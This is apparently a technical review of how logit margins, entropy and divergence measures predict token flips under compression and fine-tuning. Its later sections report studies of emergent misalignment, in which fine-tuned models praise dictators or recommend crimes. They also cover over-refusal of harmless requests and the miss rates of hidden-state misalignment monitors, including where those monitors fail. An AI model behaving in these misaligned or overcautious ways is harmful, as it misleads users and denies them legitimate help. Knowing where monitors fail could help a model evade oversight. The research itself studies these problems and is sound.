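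In Amharic, the model appears to have been overconfident before fine-tuning, although Haj Ahmed and colleagues describe the change as interference that spread out the predictions of an "already-calibrated" model. A margin can't be negative, so if it fell by 0.43, it must have averaged at least 0.43 before fine-tuning. With four options, that requires an average top probability of at least 0.57, but the model was right only 37% of the time. It was therefore overconfident by at least 20 points, so the rise in entropy probably improved its calibration. The paper doesn't report ECE, which would show whether it did.

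Where in the text a researcher measures confidence also matters. When DeepSeek-V3.1 reasoned before answering, its average entropy over the four digits fell to 0.001 bits, which implies an average top probability above 99.9%. Its accuracy was 87.5%, slightly lower than without reasoning. Haj Ahmed and colleagues note that the reasoning often contains a statement such as "the correct answer is 3", so the model only has to copy the digit. The probability of the final token then reflects how easy the digit is to copy rather than any doubt about the reasoning.

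### Low margins inside correct reasoning

A low margin was not a reliable sign of error when *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model, on GSM8K. If it were, one would expect a correct solution's lowest margin to be higher than a wrong solution's, but the paper found nearly the opposite.

One study defined instability at each token as the entropy plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current next-token distribution and the previous one. It compared the margin between the top two logits at the most unstable token with the margin one token earlier.

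| Solutions | Margin one token earlier | Margin at the most unstable token | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.12 | 0.30 | 1.82 |
| Wrong | 1.50 | 0.45 | 1.05 |

In correct solutions, the most likely token went from about 8 times as probable as the second most likely to 1.3 times as probable. In wrong solutions, it went from about 4.5 times to 1.6 times. The top two tokens therefore came closer in probability in correct solutions, and the gap between them narrowed more abruptly.

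High uncertainty still predicted errors overall. In one run with this model, the highest instability in a solution separated wrong solutions from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.66. The highest entropy alone reached 0.65, and divergence alone was no better than guessing. Across six models and the full versions of two test sets, AUROC for instability ranged from 0.57 to 0.71.

These findings are consistent because entropy depends on the probabilities of all tokens, while the logit margin compares only the top two. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43, the margin is 0.28 and the entropy is 0.68 nats. If the top two have 0.30 and 0.19 and 51 others have 0.01 each, the margin is higher, at 0.46, but the entropy is also higher, at 3.0 nats. A near-tie between two sensible continuations may be a normal part of solving a problem, while a wide spread over many tokens is more likely to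 mean that the solution has gone wrong.

Chen and colleagues interpret the sharper drop in margin in correct solutions as a decisive revision. The measurement doesn't establish this, because the two margins belong to different positions in the text. The margin can also drop sharply without a revision when an ordinary choice of word follows a token that was easy to predict, such as the end of a number.

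The sample is also small. The comparison pools 900 solutions, from 300 problems at three temperature settings, but only about 100 were correct, and some of these must be repeated solutions to the same problem. The same model solved about 42% of the full GSM8K test in other runs, compared with about 11% here, so some of the "wrong" solutions may have failed for reasons other than bad reasoning, possibly the 128-token limit on answers.

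The timing of instability may also matter. In a separate run of 100 solutions, accuracy was 46% when instability peaked in the first quarter of the text and 14% when it peaked in the second half, but the lower figure represents only two correct answers out of 14. When Chen and colleagues looked only at the first 50 tokens, accuracy was again higher for solutions with early peaks (54%) than for those with late ones (28%).

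On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reasoning, the relation reversed, and the few correct answers had higher instability than the wrong ones. The model got only 2.7% of 300 questions right, far below chance, so this result probably reflects the answer format more than reasoning. It does show that an uncertainty threshold needs testing on each new task.

A single low logit margin is weak evidence of an error, and widening it is not an improvement in itself. It helps if post-training favours the better continuation. If post-training only strengthens the continuation the model already ranked first, the model becomes more likely to choose that continuation whether it is right or wrong.

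## When a shifted margin changes the model's decision

Under greedy decoding, a change in the logits affects the next token only if it gives a different token the highest logit. The choice between two tokens changes when their target margin crosses zero. A token that leads by 3 logits is still chosen if its lead shrinks by 2.9, but one that leads by 0.02 is replaced if its lead shrinks by 0.03. The number of flips therefore depends on both how far the margins move and how many were close to zero to begin with.

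When numerical noise changes the most likely token, the changes can be heavily concentrated at positions where the top-two margin is near zero. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran Qwen2.5-0.5B in a 16-bit format at 32,640 positions, once with each text alone and once in a batch. The most likely token changed at 62 positions, all among the 4.3% of positions where the margin was below 0.05.

The same change can also flip many more decisions on one kind of question than on another. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) tested a small model that picks one of several named options, so its margins are between options instead of tokens. Compressing its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on questions resembling its training data and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. The top option led by less than 1 on 4% of the questions resembling the training data, compared with 59% of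 the benchmark questions.

### Estimating the number of flips

Felicio gives a formula for the flip rate. Let g be the margin between the top two tokens before the change, and let ρ(g) be its density, the share of positions per unit of margin. For example, if 1% of positions have a margin below 0.1, the density near zero is about 0.1. Let Δ be the shift in the margin between the same two tokens. The runner-up overtakes the leader when Δ is less than −g.

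Suppose every margin shrinks by a small amount s. The positions that flip are those with a margin below s, and their share is about ρ(0)s. If half of the margins shrink by s and the other half grow by s, only the shrinking half can flip, so the share is ρ(0)s/2. Averaging over shifts of different sizes gives

flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × E|Δ| / 2

where E|Δ| is the mean absolute shift. For Gemma 3 4B, Felicio estimated a density at zero of about 0.097 on one set of texts. A mean absolute shift of 0.2 logits would then flip about 1% of the model's predictions.

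The formula assumes that margins are as likely to shrink as to grow and that the shift doesn't depend on the size of the margin. It also assumes that the shifts are small enough that the density is roughly constant over the range they cover, and that only the second-ranked token can overtake the top one.

These assumptions held fairly well when Felicio compressed models. At positions with small margins, a median of 50.4% of the shifts were downward. The runner-up replaced the top token in a median of 87% of flips, and a lower-ranked token did in the rest. The median flip rate was 0.93 to 1.09 times the predicted rate, depending on the kind of text.

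*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) uses a similar model for single decisions. It studies compressed reward models, where a decision is which of two answers gets the higher score. If compression adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a margin m, then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tie flips half of the time, a margin of σ flips 16% of the time, and a margin of 2σ flips 2% of the time. Averaging this probability over a constant density of margins gives Felicio's formula again. Across 30 combinations of reward model and compression method, 89% to 100% of flips occurred at margins below 2σ. With a constant density, the formula would put 98% of them there.

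### Why flips grow with the square root of KL divergence

Reports on compressed models usually give the KL divergence from the original model instead of a flip rate. For a small change in the logits, the divergence at one position is approximately

KL ≈ ½ Var(Δz)

where the variance of the logit changes is taken over tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Doubling every logit change doubles the shift in the margin but quadruples the KL divergence. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, narrowing their margin by 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.0049 nats, and narrowing it by 0.4 gives 0.0196 nats. Since the flip rate is proportional to the mean shift, it grows with the square root of the divergence.

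Felicio tested this on 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models, using five sets of text. The changes included storing weights in fewer bits, setting some weights to zero, removing layers and adding random noise. Felicio fitted the flip rate as a power of the KL divergence, and the average exponent was between 0.48 and 0.53, depending on the set of text.

The exponent stays close to one half partly because two errors offset each other. Large margins are rarer than small ones, so large shifts flip fewer positions than a constant density implies. But large shifts also let more tokens ranked below the runner-up become the top choice, which adds flips. Above a divergence of about 0.25 nats, flips grew faster than the square root of the divergence. With weights stored in 2 bits, 94% to 100% of predictions flipped, so the flip rate could hardly grow further.

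The exponent was stable, but the factor that converts the square root of KL divergence into the fraction of predictions that flip ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. An average divergence of 0.01 nats could therefore correspond to anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of predictions flipping.

Most of this variation comes from averaging the divergence over positions before taking the square root. Suppose two texts have 100 positions each. In the first, the divergence is 0.01 nats at every position, and in the second, it is 1 nat at one position and zero elsewhere. Both average 0.01 nats, but the first text could have several flips, while the second can have at most one. Ordinary prose is more like the first text. Mathematical solutions are more like the second, because the model gives most tokens a probability near 1 and a few positions account for most of the divergence.

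KL divergence can therefore mislead a reader who compares results from different studies. Felicio looked at pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The compressed model with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs when the pairs could come from different models and texts, but in only 0.2% of pairs within a single model and text.

### Total variation as an estimate of the flip rate

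Total variation avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to the shift at each position. In Felicio's 802 copies, the flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29. So when the average total variation is 0.03, about 3% of predictions flip, and this estimate needs no constant fitted to the model or text.

Total variation and the flip rate can differ widely at a single position. If the leading token's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, total variation is at least 0.35, but the prediction stays the same. If two tokens with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 swap values, the prediction flips with a total variation of only 0.02. The ratio between the two quantities is close to 1 only as an average over many positions.

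A model with two possible tokens shows why. If the more likely token has probability p, a small shift Δ in the margin moves about p(1 − p)|Δ| of probability between the tokens. Plotted against the margin, p(1 − p) falls from ¼ at a tie towards zero, and the area under the curve is ½. If margins have a constant density ρ(0), average total variation is therefore ρ(0) × E|Δ| / 2, the same as the estimated flip rate.

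In real text, unlike in this case, margins become rarer further from zero, which lowers total variation relative to flips, and the probabilities of other tokens also change, which raises it. Felicio found that the two effects mostly offset each other. The ratio averaged 1.00 on school mathematics problems and 1.21 on Wikipedia text.

The ratio was further from 1 in Khan and Tiwari's model. When they rounded its weights, the median ratio was 0.92 on familiar questions and 1.83 on benchmark questions. They suggest it was higher on the benchmark questions because many of those were near-ties, but they didn't test this separately.

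### Where the predictions failed on code

Felicio also tested the relations on Python code, after recording five predictions. Two held for all eight models. The exponent for KL divergence was between 0.48 and 0.57, and flips per unit of total variation were between 0.98 and 1.05.

The other three predictions were about details of the KL conversion, and each failed for at least half of the models. One was that, for each model, every compression method would stay within 5.5% of a common curve. It failed for all eight, with deviations of up to 43%. Another was that the conversion factor could be estimated to within 15% from how unevenly the divergence was spread over tokens, and it failed for five. A likely reason is that some methods spread their changes more evenly over the code than others, which affects KL divergence and total variation differently.

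This test used new text, but all eight models came from the main study. A further test, also with predictions recorded in advance, added three new models. On code, the median number of flips per unit of total variation was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, both below the predicted minimum of 0.99. For the three new models, using the ratio from one kind of text to predict flips on another gave median errors of 10% to 16% with total variation, compared with 34% to 53% with KL divergence. Total variation predicts flips better than KL divergence does, but not precisely enough to replace counting them when both models are available.

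### Base and instruction-tuned models

The 19 models in Felicio's study include base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters. But the paper doesn't compare the base versions with the instruction-tuned ones, so it doesn't show whether instruction tuning changes the relation between total variation and flips.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the top-two margin was below 4 at about 80% of positions for two 7-billion-parameter base models on ordinary prose, but at only 41% for a small instruction-tuned model on mathematics problems. Both the model and the text differed, so these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from post-training. Measuring a base model and its tuned version on the same text would separate the effect of post-training from that of the text.

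### When the shift comes from training

Nobody seems to have tested these relations on a base model and its fine-tuned version. Felicio lists fine-tuning as untested and warns that the results may not carry over to changes that move the logits differently from random noise.

Training is likely to break the symmetry assumption because it favours particular tokens. The factor of ½ in the formula comes from assuming that only half of the shifts narrow a margin. Without that assumption, the formula becomes

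flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × E[max(−Δ, 0)]

where widened margins count as zero. The table shows how much this matters if the density at zero is 0.1 and every margin moves by 0.4 logits.

| Direction of the shifts | Estimated flip rate |
|---|---|
| All margins widen | 0% |
| Three quarters widen | 1% |
| Half widen | 2% |
| All margins narrow | 4% |

Total variation is the same in all four rows to a first approximation, because it doesn't depend on the direction of the shift. So in the two-token model with a constant density, the number of flips per unit of total variation could be anywhere from 0 to 2, instead of close to 1.

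Where a fine-tuned model falls in this range should depend on its training. RLVR often rewards tokens that were already likely, which widens their margin over the alternatives. SFT on answers to which the model assigns low probability first narrows margins, then widens them once the new token becomes more likely than the old one. A single training run can have both effects at different token positions.

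The shift can also depend on the size of the margin. For example, a gradient step that rewards the runner-up narrows the margin almost twice as much when the model is nearly certain as at a tie. Small shifts can flip only near-ties, so this dependence matters less for them than for the larger shifts that accumulate over a training run.

The ratio can fail badly when shifts depend on the margin, as Khan and Tiwari's experiments with removing layers show. Removing the top 6 of their model's 28 layers made its probabilities much too flat but changed only 0.9% of its decisions on familiar questions. Across all the layer counts they tested, the median was 0.07 flips per unit of total variation. Multiplying every margin by the same positive factor can move a lot of probability without changing any decision. Post-training that only sharpens a model's predictions would move probability in the opposite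 direction, also without changing decisions. Doubling the logits in the three-token example gave a total variation of 0.20 and kept Canberra as the top token.

Kocher and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make the same tokens more likely in many unrelated contexts. When a token becomes more likely everywhere, the margin widens where it already ranks first and narrows where it ranks second. Changes in the model's top choice may therefore mostly involve a few words.

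Post-training shifts may also be too large for the approximation. Zhou examined cases where the base and tuned models disagreed, and found that replacing only the late layers changed the top token in about half of them. Meng and colleagues also found that DAPO overrode some fairly confident predictions, which a formula based on near-ties would miss.

Some of Felicio's results involve differences that come from training. One comes from comparing ordinary Gemma 3 models with versions that Google trained to keep working well when stored in 4 bits. These pairs had 0.93 to 1.04 times the usual number of flips per unit of total variation. But this training is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, whereas post-training is usually meant to change it.

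In speculative decoding, a small model proposes tokens and a larger one checks them. Felicio paired 20 small models with larger ones from the same families. On school mathematics problems, total variation predicted how often the paired models' top tokens differed, with an average error of 3.6%. The ratio can therefore stay close to 1 even between separately trained models. Neither model in a pair was a fine-tuned version of the other, so there was no particular reason to expect training to widen or narrow the larger model's existing margins.

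Khan and Tiwari retrained some of their shortened models, but for these they report only the share of decisions that flipped, not flips per unit of total variation. Removing 8 layers changed 2.5% of decisions on familiar questions. Retraining the shortened model on correct answers raised its accuracy from 87.6% to 89.6%, but also increased its disagreement with the original model to 7.0% of decisions.

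One of Felicio's results applies to training without further assumptions. If a prediction flips, the total variation at that position must be at least half the probability gap between the original top two tokens. For example, if those tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the prediction can't flip unless total variation is at least 0.4. Reaching this minimum doesn't guarantee a flip, and most compressed models produced far fewer flips than it would allow.

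A simple, direct test would run both models in each fine-tuned pair on the same text and record flips, total variation and the share of small margins that narrowed. A ratio well below 1 would suggest that training had mostly strengthened existing choices, but confirming this would require the margins themselves.

Even an accurate flip rate doesn't show how much the flips matter. Felicio compressed Gemma 3 4B with two methods that gave the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on school math problems. One method reduced accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8. Similarly, swapping a small share of tokens after RLVR was enough to add or remove most of the accuracy gain.

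### Entropy and margin as predictors of flips

The top-two margin is a better predictor than entropy of which tokens will flip, at least when the change is small. Khan, L and Misri (2026) tested this in *Precision on Demand*, using Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K. They simulated a model that stores its weights in 8 bits but normally uses only the top 4, and recalculates a token with all 8 when its prediction looks uncertain. They checked whether entropy or margin, both measured in the 4-bit version, better identified the tokens where the 4-bit and 8-bit versions disagreed.

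The two versions had different top tokens at 3.79% of 36,724 positions. The table also covers KL divergence.

| Result | Entropy | Top-two margin |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for flips | 0.928 | 0.959 |
| Flips among the most uncertain 15% of positions | 78% | 94% |
| AUROC for the 10% of positions with the highest KL divergence | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| Share of total KL divergence in the most uncertain 15% | 59% | 55% |

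Entropy also includes uncertainty spread over unlikely tokens, which has little bearing on the top token. This makes it less useful for finding flips but slightly more useful for finding positions with high KL divergence, which depends on the whole distribution.

Even the true KL divergence was worse than the margin at finding flips. The 15% of positions with the highest divergence contained only 84% of the flips. A near-tie can flip with very little divergence, and the top token may stay the same despite a large divergence.

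Better prediction of flips didn't lead to a clear difference in accuracy. On 150 problems, the 8-bit version solved 64.0% and the 4-bit version solved 55.3%. Recalculating about 15% of tokens gave 66.0% when they were chosen by margin and 62.7% when they were chosen by entropy, but the sample is too small to show which method is better. The study also covers only one small model and one kind of problem.

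The original margin predicts flips less accurately when the model changes more. In Khan and Tiwari's model, the margin before compression predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.99 when weights were rounded to 8 bits, but only 0.78 at 3 bits. The base model's margins may therefore predict flips less accurately after extensive post-training than results for mild compression suggest.

### Training a model to have wider margins

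If small margins make a model's output sensitive to numerical noise, training could widen them. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried this by adding a penalty to the ordinary SFT loss:

loss = SFT loss + λ max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the model's two highest logits, m is the desired margin, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero where the top token already leads by at least m.

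The penalty favours whichever token the model already ranks first, even if that token is wrong. An earlier version instead widened the correct token's lead over its strongest rival, but it often pushed a lower-ranked token up towards the leader. This created new near-ties and reduced the median margin from 1.125 to 0.625.

They set m to twice the size of margin change that batching exceeded at only one position in a thousand. They doubled it because noise can lower the top token's logit and raise the second token's at the same time. But the measured change in the margin already includes both movements, so the doubling isn't strictly necessary. In a separate experiment, the doubled value did give the largest reduction in small margins relative to the loss in predictive quality.

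The main test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, fine-tuned on GSM8K. A flip is a position where the model's top token differed depending on whether the input was run alone or in a batch of 32.

| Desired margin m | Flips | Median margin at flips | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 197 | 0.125 | 35.9% |
| 0.375 | 177 | 0.125 | 34.7% |
| 0.75 | 139 | 0.125 | 33.5% |
| 1.5 | 128 | 0.125 | 33.1% |

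The largest penalty reduced flips by 35%. The share of answers that differed anywhere between the two runs fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. But accuracy fell by 2.9 points, the only statistically significant drop of the three. Stronger pressure toward a large margin can do much more damage. In the separate experiment, a desired margin of 3 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 39.5%.

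According to the flip formula, training reduced flips without eliminating them because the penalty makes margins near zero less common but doesn't change the size of the noise, which depends on the hardware and number format. With the largest penalty, the 5th-percentile margin rose from 0.375 to 0.5. This implies that small margins became about 25% less common, which is roughly in line with the 35% fall in flips. The remaining flips occurred at the same typical margin as before, so software that rechecks risky tokens can't safely use a lower margin threshold.

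Large margins shrank at the same time, with the 95th percentile falling from 13.9 to 12.0, because the penalty does nothing to preserve margins already above m. The average top-two margin could therefore fall even as the model becomes more resistant to noise.

The benefit was also limited to the kind of text used in training. Training on GSM8K did not make the model more stable on programming problems. The method failed on some model families, including GPT-2 and one of the Pythia models, and the researchers couldn't predict which would benefit. All the training experiments used models with about half a billion parameters or fewer.

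In another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on text from the same domain reduced flips by 22% and also improved the model's predictions. Running a model in 32-bit precision eliminated flips at all 32,640 positions tested, but took roughly twice the memory and computation.

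## Whether the signals predict changes in behaviour

There is little evidence so far that logit margins give early warning of changes in behaviour, though in principle they could, because a margin can move for a long time before a model's answers change. In the most detailed study, an answer margin rose early in training, but it rose almost as much when the training data presented the same material harmlessly. Token entropy did little better than random alarms in a test on repetitive text. Signals from hidden states did better, though they often detected a change as it happened instead of predicting it.

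### From margin to rate

Suppose a model chooses between two options, such as refusing a request and answering it, and m is the target margin of the first option over the second. When software samples at temperature 1, the model takes the first option at a rate of

1 / (1 + e^(−m))

In the table, training raises this margin by 1 every 100 steps. The last column gives the chance that 300 sampled answers include at least one example of the new behaviour.

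| Step | Margin | Rate when sampling | Rate under greedy decoding | Chance of seeing it in 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% | 0% | 52% |
| 200 | −4 | 1.8% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 400 | −2 | 12% | 0% | over 99.9% |
| 600 | 0 | 50% | tie | over 99.9% |
| 800 | +2 | 88% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | +4 | 98.2% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| 1,200 | +6 | 99.75% | 100% | over 99.9% |

The margin rises by the same amount from each row to the next, but the sampled rate rises by less than 2 points in the first 200 steps and by 76 points between steps 400 and 800. Under greedy decoding, the answer switches only when the margin crosses zero.

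Greedy answers alone would show no sign of the change before step 600, although the margin has been rising since the start. But sampling would also reveal the change early, since 300 samples taken at step 200 would almost certainly include an example. The margin has a clear advantage only for much rarer behaviours. At a margin of −12, a behaviour occurs about once in 160,000 samples, so few researchers would see it, but they could still measure the margin.

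How suddenly the greedy answers change also depends on how similar the prompts' margins are. If every margin starts at −6 and rises at the same rate, all the answers change at step 600. If the starting margins are spread evenly from −12 to 0, each rise of 1 changes only a twelfth of the answers.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made the related argument that many of the apparently sudden jumps in ability as models get larger come from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if all of them are right, and each token is right independently with the same probability. Raising that probability from 80% to 90% and then to 99% takes the score from 1% to 12% and then to 82%. A metric that gives credit for each correct token would show steady progress. For the same reason, a sudden change in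 a model's answers during SFT wouldn't by itself establish a phase transition.

One reply is that the abrupt metric is often the one that matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a user who receives a refusal gets no partial answer. A smooth measure also gives a warning only if someone has chosen it beforehand, which requires knowing what behaviour to look for. The underlying margin also may not move steadily, and extrapolating from its early movement would then mispredict when the behaviour changes.

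### An answer margin for misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it praise dictators or recommend crimes when people ask it about unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They found that it largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether an answer margin could predict the effects of such training on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The test used 195 pairs of answers to questions unrelated to the training data, grouped into 75 clusters by prompt. Each pair had one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length. Models already misaligned by earlier fine-tuning wrote both answers, and another model judged which one was misaligned. The margin is the total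 log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one.

Before fine-tuning, the margin averaged −79 nats and ranged from −328 to +133. The model gave no misaligned answers in 400 samples. When the rate of misaligned answers is zero, it can't show whether a model's behaviour is close to changing, but the margin can still rise or fall.

Nadaf's forecast uses only the model's state before training. The first step computes the gradient of the training loss on 64 examples and keeps the sign of each entry, which gives almost exactly the first update that the Adam optimizer would make. The forecast is then the rate at which the margin would change if the parameters moved in that direction:

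R = ∇M · u, where u = −sign(∇L)

Here M is the margin for one pair of answers and L is the training loss. A positive R means the first update favours the misaligned answer.

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model three times on the insecure code and three times on the educational version, and measured the margin at six checkpoints. The table compares the first-step reading R with the actual change in margin across the 75 clusters. The slope is the change in margin per million units of R.

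| Training data | Step | Correlation | Slope | Average rise in margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 20 | 0.80 | 1.57 | 37.4 |
| Insecure code | 375 | 0.79 | 1.60 | 39.5 |
| Educational version | 20 | 0.77 | 1.44 | 34.5 |
| Educational version | 375 | 0.78 | 1.49 | 35.0 |

A correlation of 0.8 means that the first-step reading accounts for about 64% of the variance between clusters, a lot for a measurement taken before any training. Nadaf argues from the flat slope that training doesn't create this pattern partway through. If it did, the slope would start near zero and grow.

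The flat slope is weaker evidence for long-range forecasting. With insecure code, 95% of the average rise had happened by step 20, and the margin barely moved over the next 355 steps. The reading therefore predicted a fast initial change that lasted, but there was no later transition to predict. Extrapolating the margin at its average speed over the first 20 steps would have given a rise of about 700 nats by step 375, far more than the actual rise.

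### Where the margin and the answers disagreed

The margin didn't match how the models behaved. Nadaf sampled 400 answers from each fine-tuned model and had another model score them. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The margin had risen slightly more with insecure code, so if anything the two measures ranked the datasets in opposite orders.

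Most of the forecast reflects how easily each prompt's margin moves under any fine-tuning. The first-step readings for the two datasets correlated at 0.99 across clusters, and the reading for one dataset predicted the changes caused by the other nearly as well. The reading was higher for insecure code in 69% of clusters, but the average difference was about 7% of the level the two datasets shared.

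The reading was also positive for harmless data. Once adjusted for gradient size, the average was higher for ordinary chat data than for insecure code, and higher still for insecure code whose answers were paired with the wrong prompts. An alarm that goes off whenever the first update favours misaligned answers would therefore also go off during harmless training.

A separate experiment shows the same problem after training. Nadaf trained one model on bad data from four subject areas and another on the same amount of harmless data, also from four areas. The log-probability of the misaligned answers rose by 128 nats with the bad data and by 115 with the harmless data. Yet when sampled, the first model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time and the second only 1.0%.

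The aligned answers also became more likely in this experiment, by 62 to 84 nats across the models tested. This makes the full margin harder to interpret, because it depends on the difference between two large increases. The bad data raised the full margin only 6.3 nats more than the harmless data did. Nadaf doesn't identify why the aligned answers became more likely. One possibility is that fine-tuned models wrote both answers in each pair, so almost any fine-tuning makes their general style more likely.

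The two-option formula can't convert the size of the margin into a rate of misaligned answers. After training on insecure code, the average margin was still about −40 nats, which would make misaligned answers practically impossible if the model had only two options. But the model can write many misaligned answers besides the one in each pair, and a few prompts with unusually high margins may produce most of the misaligned answers. Setting an alarm threshold therefore requires calibrating the margin against observed behaviour.

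The study has one author and covers one model and one fine-tuning method. The effect may also vary between models. Nadaf cites *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which found that emergent misalignment mostly failed to reproduce across models with public weights.

### Refusal margins

Refusals are closer to the two-option case, since a model mostly either refuses a request or answers it. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, study models that refuse harmless requests because they look risky. They define the refusal preference margin as

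m = log P(refusal | x) − log P(helpful answer | x)

for a harmless prompt x.

Their analysis explains how training on correct examples can cause wrong refusals. Let g be the average loss gradient when the model learns to refuse harmful prompts. Let gᵣ and gₕ be the gradients for a refusal and a helpful answer to the harmless prompt. A training step with learning rate η then changes the margin by about

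η(gᵣ · g − gₕ · g)

For example, if the two products are 0.5 and 0.2, both answers become more likely, but the margin rises by 0.3η. The model moves towards refusing a harmless request even though no training example contains such a refusal.

Chen, Hao and colleagues measured these gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from harmful prompts were indeed more similar to those for refusing the harmless prompts than to those for answering them. They were also concentrated in a few directions, which lets their effects add up over many examples. But the formula applies to one small step on harmful prompts, and a real batch also contains harmless prompts with helpful answers, which push the margin down.

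GOAL takes the update computed from these harmless prompts and removes the part that lies in the few directions typical of refusals. It also trains the model to keep its hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts apart. The paper reports a relative improvement of up to 14% on wrong refusals over the next-best method, and slightly better safety. Because GOAL combines two changes, this improvement doesn't show that a lower margin led to fewer wrong refusals.

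A margin between two particular answers can also misrepresent the refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 20% of the time, using 10 equally likely wordings, and helps 80% of the time, using a million equally likely wordings. Each refusal has a probability of 2%, while each helpful answer has a probability of 0.00008%. The margin is about 10 nats in favour of refusing, although the model usually helps.

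The margin can also fall without any drop in refusals. If training triples the probability of the chosen helpful answer by taking probability only from other helpful answers, the margin falls by 1.1 nats, but the model still refuses 20% of the time. To test whether the margin is useful, a researcher would need to measure it and the sampled refusal rate for each prompt before and after training. A margin between all refusals and all other answers would determine the refusal rate exactly, but estimating it usually requires sampling.

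### Monitoring hidden states during training

A model's hidden states may carry information about its behaviour that a margin between two fixed answers misses. Nadaf found a small set of directions in the hidden states that differed depending on whether the prompt described the writer as reckless or careful. Removing these directions throughout a fine-tuning run reduced judged misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. The intervention also removed the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so its effect may not be specific to misalignment.

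In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used hidden states to warn of emergent misalignment. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote instructions that expressed it and instructions that contradicted it, and took the average difference between the resulting hidden states as the trait's direction.

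During fine-tuning, the researchers ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every 10 steps and recorded how far its average hidden state had moved along each of seven directions. A statistical model used these seven numbers to predict the share of misaligned answers and raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of the model's actual answers to be misaligned.

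They trained the monitor on runs with four datasets and tested it on 36 runs with three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The test runs contained 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Main direction of change only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
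| Overall size of the change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The monitor also did well in a matched comparison like the one between insecure and educational code. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the harmless training moved the hidden states 72% as far as the dangerous training. The monitor still flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints across all four models, and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

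These are good detection results, but the monitor rarely gave advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised its first alarm before the change in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioural test. All five of its false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous.

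The alarm threshold was set on runs that trained only a small set of added weights, and it often failed to carry over to other kinds of training. When training updated all of a model's weights, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. It missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that was not used to develop the monitor, though recalibrating on that model reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and it remained unreliable on them even after recalibration.

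The comparison doesn't include token entropy or a logit margin, so it doesn't show how well they would have done. Adding them would be simple, because first-token entropy could be measured on the same 115 prompts at every checkpoint, and a margin could be measured on a fixed set of answer pairs.

### Entropy as an early alarm

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested token entropy as an alarm for repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the token limit. These loops happen within a single answer rather than over a training run, but the test shows how an apparently excellent signal can give no warning.

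They sampled 10 answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three instruction-tuned models and marked the token where each loop began. A loop is easy for the model to predict, so their entropy rule raises an alarm when average entropy over recent tokens is low. A similar rule uses the average −log p of those tokens. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the hidden state at one layer as input, to recognise an approaching loop.

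They set every threshold on separate validation prompts so that at most 5% of healthy answers raised an alarm. For comparison, they calculated the results for random alarms, which flag each token with the same small probability, under the same 5% limit on false alarms. In the table, the "confidence rules" are the entropy rule and the −log p rule. The last column is the product of the other two percentages.

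| Model | Signal | Loops with an alarm | Share of those alarms that came before the loop | Loops with advance warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Random alarms | 32% | 25% | 8% |
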